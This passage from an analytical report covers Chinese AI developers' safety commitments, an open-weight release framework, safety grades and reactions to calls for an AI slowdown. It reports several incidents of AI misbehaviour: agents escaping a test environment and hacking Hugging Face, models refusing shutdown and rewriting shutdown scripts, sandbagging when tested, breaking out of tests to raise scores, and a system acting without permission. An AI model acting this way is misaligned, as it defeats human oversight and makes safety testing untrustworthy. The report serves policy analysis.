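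The last stage, **risk governance**, assigns responsibility. The developer needs internal review and audits, and so do the companies that adapt the model or host it for others. Websites that distribute models matter because they can still check who downloads one. Tse and colleagues leave open who should be responsible for the harm when someone alters a published model and misuses it.

### From four dimensions to a release decision

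The red and yellow lines were written for AI in general, so the developer has to adjust them for open release. Tse and colleagues do this with four dimensions, which are easier to follow using the example of a model that is good at finding software flaws.

The **deployment environment** is where people use the model and under what supervision. Filters and monitoring on a developer's own service might catch someone preparing an attack, but nobody monitors a downloaded copy, which its owner can run anywhere.

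The **threat source** is whoever or whatever could cause the harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced groups whose expertise and computers match the model developer's. They warn against considering each group separately, because a professional team can remove the safeguards once and upload the result for ordinary users to download, giving them a dangerous model they could not have made themselves.

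The **enabling capability** is what the model can do to make an attack possible. The developer of a closed model can assess the product as it will run, but a developer that releases the weights must assess the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could produce from them.

**Societal resilience** is how well society can withstand an attack and recover. An attack using the same model does less damage if hospitals and power companies repair their software within days than if they take a year. Open release can also improve resilience, because defenders can use the model to find flaws before attackers do.

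The first three dimensions together determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much of it society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when it creates more danger than society can absorb. An open model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, and a capability that is acceptable behind a monitored service may put an open model in the yellow or red zone.

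Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgment instead of a formula or a separate test for each dimension. This is reasonable because nobody knows how to measure resilience on the same scale as hacking skill, but it leaves a lot of discretion to a developer that wants to publish a model. Tse and colleagues also write about the resilience of "the receiving society", although an open model reaches every society at once. A cautious developer would have to consider the countries least able to defend themselves, including many of the poorer countries that open models are supposed to help.

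### Why loss of control is missing

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights increases that risk more than releasing a closed model does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. They keep the general framework's red lines for loss of control, so a model that crossed one should still not be published, but they seem to require no extra caution about this risk for open models.

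This argument has some merit. An AI system able to escape human control might also escape from a company that kept its weights private, and open weights allow many more researchers to look for warning signs. But a developer that finds its closed model resisting correction can switch it off for everyone, while the developer of an open model would have to persuade everyone with a copy to switch it off. People can also remove the training that makes an open model accept correction, just as they can remove its refusal to discuss weapons.

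Waiting for evidence is a poor rule when the decision is irreversible. If an open model provided the first clear sign of trouble, developers could improve the rules for later models but could do nothing about the copies already in use. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter thresholds for misuse for this same reason. The gap is especially awkward for Zhipu because it is spending money on recursive self-improvement.

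### Is Zhipu bound by it?

Nothing in the framework binds Zhipu, not even to apply the process to any of its models. Throughout, Tse and colleagues "recommend" what developers "should" do, and they describe the document as a foundation for others to build on. The framework names no executive who can stop a release and sets no test score at which a release must stop. Three of the eight contributors work for Zhipu, but neither Zhang Peng nor Tang Jie is among them.

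The framework therefore doesn't fulfill Zhipu's promise in Seoul to publish its own thresholds and explain what it would do if its models reached them. But it makes that promise much easier to keep. Zhipu could adopt the text as company policy, name the person who decides and add its own test results. A short announcement by Zhang Peng would be enough to start.

The framework also shows that anyone can do little once a published model turns out to belong in the red zone. Tse and colleagues can recommend only "ecosystem-level responses", which means relying on websites, hosting companies and defenders to limit the damage. This is the most direct answer any of the six companies has given on what happens when an open model proves dangerous.

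### An example: the release of GLM-5.2

Zhipu released GLM-5.2, a 753-billion-parameter model, to paying subscribers on 13 June 2026 and published the full weights three days later (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). The framework came out five months later, so the release could not have violated it. But Zhipu had already promised in Seoul to assess risks before release, and the GLM-5.2 release shows how much the company would have to change if it adopted the new process.

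| Stage | What the developer should do | What is public about GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Describe how people could misuse the open model or cause accidents with it | No known description |
| Thresholds | State which red and yellow lines apply | None known |
| Analysis | Retrain the model to be dangerous, test it and compare it with existing tools | Scores for ability, but no known tests for danger |
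| Evaluation | Choose a zone and a method of release | Full weights after three days, with no known explanation |
| Mitigation | Filter the training data and document the safeguards | Training data undisclosed; a technical report |
| Governance | Name who decides and let auditors in before release | No clear governance structure |

Three sources suggest that Zhipu published no safety tests for GLM-5.2. NVIDIA's page for the model lists only tests of ability, in fields such as mathematics, science and programming. Handy AI's newsletter, *Model Drop*, reports that the launch included a technical report but no full safety card, the document in which developers usually describe safety tests. The newsletter is a weak source, since it gives the model less than half its actual size. But the Future of Life Institute, whose evidence ends ten days before the launch, also found little of substance on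 how Zhipu assesses risk, though it credited the company with some useful arrangements for responding to incidents. Zhipu may have tested GLM-5.2 privately, which would satisfy part of the Seoul text but not the duty to be open about testing.

Without test results, outsiders can apply the four dimensions only roughly. The deployment environment was as open as possible. The MIT license allows almost any use, and Zhipu advertised "no regional limits" in the model's documentation, as quoted by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware. The model's size narrows the threat source because few people own computers that can run it, but one capable team could run an altered version and rent it out to others.

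A powerful open model adds more danger when its closed rivals are unavailable, so the comparison with existing tools depends on which ones people could get. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that GLM-5.2 led all open models on one test of office work that June and came third overall, behind two Claude models from Anthropic. The test didn't measure danger, but it places the model near the frontier. The day before GLM-5.2 came out, the US government had restricted access to Anthropic's most capable models, and Anthropic had suspended one of them.

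On 14 August Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, whose cyber capabilities it considered risky enough to require a more careful release. Trusted security organizations first tested the model under controlled conditions. Other users then got access through Zhipu's service, and Zhipu published the full weights only after it finished its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues cite this as an example of good practice.

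But GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. Zhipu said that every gain came from additional training after the base model was finished, according to SemiAnalysis. By the time Zhipu became cautious, a group with the right data and expertise had already had two months' access to weights from which it might have developed similar capabilities. The framework's worst-case test is meant to catch this problem by assessing what a team as capable as the developer, in this case Zhipu, could get out of a model.

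This shows that a test of GLM-5.2 exactly as released would have been inadequate, and that Zhipu had good reason to run the harder test before 16 June. It doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 belonged in the yellow zone, because Zhipu's additional training may have needed data and skills that no malicious group has.

GLM-5.3 is nevertheless the best evidence so far that Zhipu will delay a release for safety. The delay probably cost the company little, because customers could pay to use GLM-5.3 through Zhipu's service while they waited for the free weights. The account of the evaluations also comes from Zhipu itself. Still, the company treated releasing the weights as a decision that required evidence, which it is not known to have done in June.

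### The latest independent grades

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud a D- for safety and DeepSeek an F. Their scores were 0.88, 0.87 and 0.47 respectively, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. In December 2025 Zhipu and DeepSeek had each received a D, and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The institute's index does not cover Baidu, MiniMax or 01.AI.

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from public documents. They also sent each company a survey. Zhipu answered it, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not (also reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best. They included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged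 the six results.

| Area | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |
| Overall | D- | D- | F | C+ |

The three companies did best in the current harms category, which includes how well a model resists misuse in standard tests. Reviewers found Alibaba's results stronger than expected and praised it for disclosing when its models behave in unintended ways. They also thought the company had properly handled an incident in which one of its systems acted without permission.

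None of the three companies has a safety framework, so much of the credit they received for safety frameworks was for other things. The reviewers counted the Chinese commitments, though one dismissed them as generic. They thought the grades largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative, and described relying entirely on government guidance as "complete passivity" in the face of extreme risk.

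The grades measure what companies disclose more than how safe their models are. A company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing would do badly, and the companies that publish most are American. To reduce this bias, the institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each area. Some companies outside China also got low grades. Elon Musk's xAI and France's Mistral both failed, and Mistral came last of the nine companies.

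The institute is not a neutral party either, since one of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own call for a ban on superintelligence. This would help Zhipu, whose chief executive signed the call, so the 0.01 difference between Zhipu and Alibaba is meaningless. The larger gap between these two and DeepSeek is more informative, because DeepSeek got a lower grade than both in three of the six areas and never got a higher grade than either.

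Zhipu's grade is also the most out of date. The evidence stops on 3 June 2026, before Tang's pledge to fund interpretability, the staged release of GLM-5.3 and the framework with Concordia. It also stops before Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.2, which would have counted against the company. In the next edition, Zhipu's grade for risk assessment could reasonably rise if it publishes the results of the GLM-5.3 evaluations, and its grade for safety frameworks could rise if it adopts the rules its staff helped to write.

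## Would they work with American labs, or slow down alongside them?

Some leaders of the six Chinese companies have called for international cooperation, but none is known to have made a concrete safety offer to an American lab. In September 2026, the heads of three American labs called for slower progress, and none of the Chinese leaders is known to have replied in public.

### General calls and concrete offers

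Most of what they have said about cooperation is general. In his letter of 11 July 2026, Tang Jie promised that Zhipu would take part in international governance to prevent misuse. At Wuzhen on 3 November, Alibaba's Joe Tsai said everyone should work together on the problems of AI ethics and governance. Neither named a lab, a research topic or a date.

Zhang Peng and Tang have signed more specific proposals. In March 2024, Zhang signed the Beijing statement, which encouraged visiting-researcher programs and international workshops on AI safety. That September, Tang signed the Venice statement, which called for research into verification, or ways for one country to check another's safety claims. But both texts address scientists and governments in general, and neither man is known to have followed up by inviting researchers from OpenAI or Anthropic to Zhipu.

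Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have also accepted some common rules. In the Seoul commitments they promised, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did, to "work toward information sharing". The text doesn't specify what they should share or with whom.

In October 2018 Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, a forum on the responsible use of AI that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other American companies had founded. Baidu left in 2020, before the current generation of models existed.

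Cooperation with American companies has been easier when it was commercial. In Dubai in February 2025, Tsai confirmed that Apple had chosen Alibaba for its iPhones in China and said, "They want to use our AI to power their phones." That deal has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Robin Li, Eddie Wu, Liang Wenfeng, Yan Junjie and Kai-Fu Lee are not known to have proposed joint safety research or safety talks with a Western lab.

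### Chip limits and lost access to American models

The leaders have said more about American limits on chip sales. On an earnings call in November 2023, Li said Baidu had enough chips in reserve to keep improving Ernie for another year or two. In April 2024, Tsai said on a podcast that Chinese AI was perhaps two years behind the leading American companies and that the chip restrictions had affected Alibaba. That July, Liang told 暗涌 that DeepSeek did not lack money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

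Later statements were more confident. In a Reuters interview in March 2025, Lee called the restrictions a "double-edged sword", saying they caused short-term trouble but forced Chinese companies to innovate. Tsai said much the same in Turin in October 2026. Both statements reassure customers and investors, so Liang's admission of weakness is better evidence of how much the restrictions hurt. However, his admission is more than two years old, and Chinese chips have improved since.

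American labs have also closed their services to Chinese companies. After OpenAI blocked developers in China in July 2024, Zhipu, Baidu and Alibaba competed for them with discounts or free help switching. Anthropic went further in September 2025 by cutting off companies anywhere in the world with controlling owners in China. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the US Senate, said no other frontier developer had done this. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule could apply to Alibaba and would cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to 环球时报's *商业炒作！美国一AI模型扬言禁止中企使用* (2025).

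Given the cost, Anthropic seems to have meant what it said about keeping its technology from Chinese competitors. Zhipu responded with another switching offer, this time for Claude users. No leader of the six companies is known to have asked for access to American models in exchange for a safety commitment.

### Amodei's two requests

The September 2026 call for a slowdown had been building for weeks. In a test that OpenAI disclosed in July, its AI agents left their restricted environment, connected to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a website that distributes open models. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government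 to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Willison counted 1,324 signatories, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

Amodei wrote in an essay published on 12 September that leading labs "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". According to 澎湃新闻, his reasons were that AI was increasingly able to help build its successors, and that he feared swarms of agents like those in the OpenAI incident might take control of the whole internet within six to twelve months.

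Under his plan, outside evaluators with extensive access would first work inside the labs and monitor their safety practices. The companies would then coordinate with one another, and finally countries would too. Altman agreed the same weekend and said pacing had been a major topic at OpenAI for weeks. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." At that point, none of the three had announced a limit on capabilities or a date for pausing.

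In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted action against chip smuggling and Chinese use of data centers abroad. But he wrote that pacing AI development globally would require cooperation with China, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026).

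The two requests fit together if the aim is to keep the United States ahead. An American lab can slow down and keep its lead only if its competitors are far behind, and withholding chips keeps them there. From Beijing, the same combination looks like a request to slow down while the United States controls the supply of chips. ABC News quoted Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asking what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to computing power.

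Anthropic's record made the essay harder for Chinese readers to trust, because the company had openly stated a competitive motive. In a policy paper on two possible outcomes for 2028, it had written that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China's Communist Party to catch up. Chhabra had told the Senate that advanced chips and chipmaking tools were the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could close the gap.

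The call for joint restraint also came at a bad time. Four days earlier, on 8 September, three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The agencies named three of the six companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu), among others, and said that the Chinese government was probably aware, according to Associated Press (2026). The call came from the head of one of the labs these companies were accused of copying.

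钛媒体's *科技巨头呼吁AI减速，马斯克、奥特曼等罕见赞同* (2026), a Chinese technology commentary published the next day, was subtitled "Perhaps AI's speed is not what [the tech giants] want to slow" (或许，想要放缓的不是AI的速度).

### What Beijing said in reply

News reports ran together official replies to two different events, the distillation advisory and Amodei's essay:

| Date | Who spoke | What prompted it | Main message |
|---|---|---|---|
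| 9 September | Commerce ministry | The advisory | The accusations are baseless; China will talk on equal terms but retaliate against new restrictions |
| 9 September | Foreign ministry (Mao Ning) | The advisory | China's AI comes from its own efforts |
| 13 September | Global Times, a state-run newspaper, in an editorial | The essay | It is a "Cold War playbook" for AI |
| 14 September | Foreign ministry (Guo Jiakun) | The slowdown call and Amodei's remarks about China | Threat narratives and confrontation disrupt global governance |

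Only the foreign ministry officially replied to Amodei's essay. Stan reported that the commerce ministry had called the essay further proof of American technological hegemony, but this seems to be a mistake. The Chinese text in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) shows that the commerce ministry used nearly the same words about the distillation advisory on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared.

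In Xinhua's English version of that short reply, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served no one's interest and that all parties should promote open and inclusive development. The Chinese phrase translated as "fear-mongering" is 散播各种威胁叙事, literally "spreading all kinds of threat narratives", so Beijing could be dismissing warnings about dangerous AI or, equally, claims that China is a threat.

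The question Guo was answering doesn't make it fully clear which he meant. In Xinhua's Chinese report, the question begins with the call by Amodei, Altman and Musk for a slowdown. But 法治日报's *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026), published the next day in an official legal newspaper, describes a question about American companies calling Chinese AI a threat and doesn't mention the slowdown. The second meaning is more likely, since Guo went on to condemn confrontation and vicious competition. He didn't say in either version whether China would accept a slowdown.

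In its earlier statement, the commerce ministry showed some willingness to talk. A spokesperson said the industry was at a critical stage, with risks repeatedly emerging, and offered "constructive and professional discussions" through the AI dialogue that the two governments had agreed to hold.

### No known reply from the six companies

The company leaders had plenty of chances to respond. Tang's post on Zhipu's first loop of self-improvement came five days after the essay and was about the process that worried Amodei, but he didn't say whether anyone should slow down. He also said at a scientists' congress on 17 October that AI must now learn from people how to solve complex problems, according to 东方财富网's *智谱唐杰：以前AI从数据中学习，现在AI要向人类学习* (2026). That short report doesn't mention the slowdown.

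Wu gave his Apsara keynote ten days after the essay, Tsai spoke in Turin in October and at Wuzhen in November, and Zhang gave a long speech that month. Accounts of these appearances include no response to Amodei. Li, Yan, Liang and Lee are not known to have commented. The "Chinese leaders" in the December headline *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) are AI experts.

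Zhang's silence is the most surprising, because he had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence less than a year earlier. But by 14 September the foreign ministry had condemned part of the essay, and anyone who praised Amodei risked seeming to support a ban on chip sales to China. This would have been especially awkward for Zhang, because Zhipu is already on the US Entity List. He could have supported a slowdown while rejecting the chip limits, but neither he nor the other leaders did. This suggests caution, but it doesn't show that they oppose slowing down.

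Their companies did not visibly change course. Three days after the essay, *Chinese tech firms deepen open source push amid AI pacing debate* (Jing, 2026) described Chinese companies as pressing ahead with open-source tools and large-scale deployment.

### Xu Zhijun's answer: catch up first

Outside the six companies, Xu Zhijun did respond. He is a rotating chairman of Huawei, which makes AI chips and trains its own models. He said that people in China probably feel the risks of AI much less strongly than people in the American industry, according to 快科技's *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026), a news item of 8 October. He said Chinese developers should therefore concentrate on catching up, and that once their technology was advanced enough, they would see the dangers and reach the same judgment as the American labs. He also wanted to balance development with controlling risk.

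Xu predicted that Chinese companies would come to agree with the American warnings, which is a more generous view than that of the Global Times. His account is also psychologically plausible, since a lab whose agents have never escaped a test has not had the kind of shock that OpenAI had. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios, and it led OpenAI to pause its own training for a time.

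But the advice is risky as a policy. A developer can learn from another's accident without repeating it, as airlines do from each other's crashes. Zhipu was still behind in July, when Tang took another company's caution as a warning, and in August, when it delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights. Waiting is particularly dangerous for companies that publish their weights, because they cannot recall a model once it is out.

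Xu also has a commercial interest in whether AI developers slow down. Huawei sells chips to Chinese developers who are trying to catch up, and they would need fewer chips in a slowdown.

### Would a slowdown freeze the American lead?

Xu's remark raises the question of whether a joint slowdown would permanently keep companies that are behind from catching up. Several Chinese analysts thought it would. In Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, accused the American labs of turning a short-term lead into "lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University added that established companies can afford audits and safety tests more easily than newcomers can.

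To support the charge, the newspaper pointed out that reports of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion on the stock market had come out the day before Amodei's essay, that the company was buying enormous amounts of computing power, and that OpenAI had just released a new flagship model. These facts justify some suspicion, but a self-interested proposal can still be good for the other side. Altman had also said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, partly because of the concerns about safety.

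Whether the lead freezes depends on the kind of slowdown. Suppose an American lab stands at 100 on some scale of capability and a Chinese lab at 80. The American lab gains 10 points a year and the Chinese lab 15, because it is easier to follow a known path than to find one. The numbers are invented, but they show how differently the possible deals would work:

| Arrangement | American gain per year | Chinese gain per year | Time until the gap closes |
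|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 10 | 15 | 4 years |
| Both halve their pace | 5 | 7.5 | 8 years |
| Both stop at once | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Only the American lab halves its pace | 5 | 15 | 2 years |
| Nobody may go beyond 100 | 0 | 15 | 16 months |
| The American lab halves its pace; chip limits cut the Chinese gain to 5 | 5 | 5 | Never |

The analysts' fear is justified for an immediate stop and for the last arrangement, which is roughly what Amodei's two requests would produce if chip limits work well. It is partly justified if both sides halve their pace. But a follower gains a great deal if only the leader slows down, or if both accept a fixed ceiling that the leader has already reached.

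American officials have the opposite worry, that an agreement would give away the American lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", as quoted by the Center for American Progress. The same agreement could not both give away the lead and preserve it, so people on the two sides seem to have different agreements in mind.

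The table probably exaggerates how fast a follower would catch up with a slower leader. Chinese labs learn from American papers and products, and some of them may train on the answers of American models. If American labs produced less new work, Chinese labs would have less to learn from. In the American newsletter post *America First*, mtslive assumes that only the United States can produce frontier models and asks whether it could therefore slow AI down by itself. The commerce ministry would dispute that the learning goes only one way, since it says that American companies distill Chinese models too. The more the followers depend on the leader, the less the United States would lose by slowing down alone, and the less Zhipu or DeepSeek would gain.

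A slowdown would still make Chinese companies safer, even if they never caught up. If a swarm of American agents took control of the internet, as Amodei fears, Chinese hospitals, banks and factories would suffer too. With more time, the leading lab might find the fault that would allow this before releasing the agents, and its competitors could then avoid it in their own systems. Xu's remark helps explain why Chinese companies may undervalue this benefit, because people who feel little danger see little point in giving anything up to reduce it.

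### Terms a Chinese company might accept

None of the six companies has published conditions for joining a slowdown, so any list of terms is partly guesswork. As followers, they would probably prefer a limit on what models can do to a slowdown that applies equally to everyone. Zhipu would have the least reason to refuse such a limit on self-improvement. Zhang and Tang have already endorsed the Beijing red line on it, and Tang's account of Zhipu's current work is consistent with that line. Agreeing to it with Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore change little for Zhipu at first, although the company might later have to slow down when human reviewers couldn't keep up. A broader limit on agents would hold it back far more, because agents are central to Tang's Touch High plan.

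A Chinese company would also want proof that American labs obey the same rules. In August, an account linked to China's state broadcaster said the United States must prove that its AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit requirements before the governments can hold serious talks, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The account doesn't speak for the companies, but they would find it hard to accept less than what state media demand.

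Anthropic has accepted that restraint must be mutual. According to a Fudan University analysis, its earlier proposal for a pause was conditional on labs in several countries stopping at the same time, with effective verification. The main difficulty is deciding who would verify the pause. Zhipu would probably not let American evaluators work in its offices, and Anthropic would not admit Chinese ones. The two countries could instead agree on the tests and each use its own evaluators, but each would then have to trust the other's results.

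Chips are the hardest term to negotiate. Chinese companies would want Washington to relax its limits on chips, or at least promise not to tighten them, but Amodei considers those limits necessary for a safe slowdown. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, an American blog post, proposes that the two countries negotiate a cap on the electrical power of new data centers. Inspectors can check a building's power supply far more easily than a model's capabilities. But an equal cap on new centers would preserve the United States' existing advantage in computing power. China would have reason to ask instead for an equal cap on the total power of all data centers, which would let it catch up, and the United States would have reason to refuse.

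The companies' willingness to slow down would also depend on which models an agreement covered. Guo Tao, an AI investor interviewed by 澎湃新闻, thought a general slowdown was unworkable but supported controlling how fast the riskiest frontier models are developed, as long as applications and less capable models were not restricted. This would suit 01.AI, which now adapts other companies' models, and Alibaba, which earns money from AI in many products. An agreement that also restricted open weights would be harder for DeepSeek, given Liang's promise to investors.

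Exchanging reports of accidents would require much less trust. OpenAI has already disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Alibaba has had an incident of its own. Companies could tell each other how an AI agent got out and what stopped it without slowing down, handing over chips or admitting foreign inspectors. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI could start without a new agreement, since they promised in Seoul to work toward sharing information.

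## How closely do their statements follow state policy?

Obedience to the government can't explain everything the leaders say. Zhang Peng of Zhipu had already signed a call to ban superintelligence, which the government has not endorsed, when Beijing criticized Dario Amodei's essay in September 2026. After that criticism, though, none of the six companies' leaders publicly took up Amodei's call for a slowdown, as we would expect if they took their positions from the government.

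### The official position

Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, summarized most of China's position on 15 September 2026, when reporters asked about the American calls for a slowdown. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he said China puts equal emphasis on development and security, wants AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", and supports the United Nations as the main channel for governing it. He also wanted stronger safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control".

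The day before, Guo had complained of "fear-mongering". His ministry said in a post on X that he was responding to claims that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security (reproduced in Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework Amid Rising Concerns*, 2026). So he was probably not dismissing warnings about dangerous AI.

State policy calls for equal emphasis on development and security, but favors development. TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, repeats this call for equal emphasis in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), but calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) in the same sentence. Singer and colleagues also found in 2025 that Chinese leaders were worried about AI safety but put economic growth first.

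In a statement about AI risk, "controllable" (可控) usually means that people can direct an AI system and stop it. In industrial policy, it often means that no foreign supplier can cut China off. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) quotes the founder of the chipmaker Moore Threads, who wants AI development to rest on "independence and controllability". Other executives who praise controllable AI may likewise be talking about the supply of chips.

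The state has supported open source since its 2021 five-year plan, and state media praise it too. In the Global Times in August 2026, Chen and Gu began their account of China's AI strength with Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot had just released for anyone to download.

Xi Jinping has become more direct about AI risk. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said that AI should "always remain under human control" (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026).

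The Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further on 16 November. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to jacquesthibs. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the journal did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Other official bodies are less worried. A major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in a report because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

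### What the safety framework says about loss of control and open models

The AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance, not law, but it shows companies what regulators worry about. Its first version, from September 2024, said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control.

The second version, from September 2025, added that this could follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence. It also made "preventing loss of control" a principle. According to an expert commentary on the regulator's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

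Version 2.0 also covered open models much more extensively. Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed this to how quickly Chinese developers were releasing them. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* noted that small open models had made it easier for newcomers to build AI products.

Version 3.0, published on 14 September 2026, treats loss of control as a problem that has begun to appear. Its preface says that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend (自加速态势) through recursive self-improvement, and that people must watch whether its speed and direction will escape their control. It then describes reported incidents in which models refused to shut down and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script. In other reported incidents, models deliberately performed worse when they detected that they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment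 and into real outside systems to raise their scores. TC260 warns that such behavior could make AI harder to interrupt and tests less reliable.

The technical guidance also calls for research into shared rules for catastrophic risk. It repeats Xi's July demand for human control almost word for word, which shows how quickly a leader's phrase can enter such documents.

Version 3.0 is more balanced on open models than most company leaders are. It criticizes closed models because their safety rules are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit. But it also says that people can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that its developer cannot repair every copy. Tang Jie of Zhipu and Joe Tsai of Alibaba make the first point but don't answer the second.

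Companies carry the main responsibility under the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. According to CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), they must build safety into every stage of a product's life, from design to withdrawal. However, a company cannot withdraw model weights once it has published them.

### The dialogue with Washington

After Xi visited the United States in late September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits and said the next round would be in November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Xinhua's short notice mentioned only AI.

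If an American AI agent escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate. A quick warning through the incident channel could help officials tell an accident from an act of war. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

As of early December, it remains unclear whether the November round took place. Xi and Donald Trump did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews reported their differences in its headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), and Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls were unresolved. The day after the meeting, according to jacquesthibs, Trump said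 that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was a little more specific, saying they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

These are agreements between governments. Thorbecke (2026) argued in an October column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, that companies and researchers also need direct channels for sharing safety information. The September agreement at least makes it safer for company leaders to talk about cooperation. At Wuzhen in November, Tsai made a general call for everyone to work together on AI governance, which is therefore weaker evidence of his own views than it would have been a year earlier.

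### Timing, wording and divergence

Three questions help to separate a leader's own view from the official line: did the statement come before or after the policy it resembles, did the leader use official phrases, and did he say something the state had not?

All three tests can mislead. Executives sometimes hear about a policy before the public does, so a statement made before the policy is announced may still be repeating it. They can also use official phrases to make an unwelcome argument easier to accept. Divergence is the most informative test, but adding to what the state has said takes less courage than contradicting it.

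| Statement | Timing | Wording | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Li, May 2018: AI must be *anquan* and controllable | After the national AI plan of 2017 used similar words | Official | None |
| Robin Li, July 2024: open models are an "IQ tax" | After the state backed open source in 2021 | His own | Clear |
| Yan Junjie, July 2025: nobody will monopolize AI | Same day and conference as Premier Li Qiang's warning about AI monopoly | A shared theme | Yan was more optimistic |
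| Eddie Wu, September 2025: superintelligence is coming | A month after a state plan to spread AI through the economy | His own | The state had not made superintelligence a goal |
| Chen Deli, November 2025: AI may cause mass unemployment | After version 2.0 discussed effects on jobs | His own | Darker than the official line |

Robin Li of Baidu contradicted official policy most clearly, but over open weights rather than the dangers of AI. He suffered no visible punishment. The state evidently encouraged companies to publish their models but did not require it, so an executive could disagree on business grounds.

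Li's speech of May 2026 differed less obviously from official guidance. He looked forward to agents that need far less human intervention. That same month, regulators issued guidelines telling developers to make sure they could detect and block improper behavior by agents, and saying that users should keep the final decision. A company could build the agents Li described and still follow the guidelines, but he emphasized the agents' freedom rather than the control over them that regulators stressed.

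### Tsai's speech at Wuzhen

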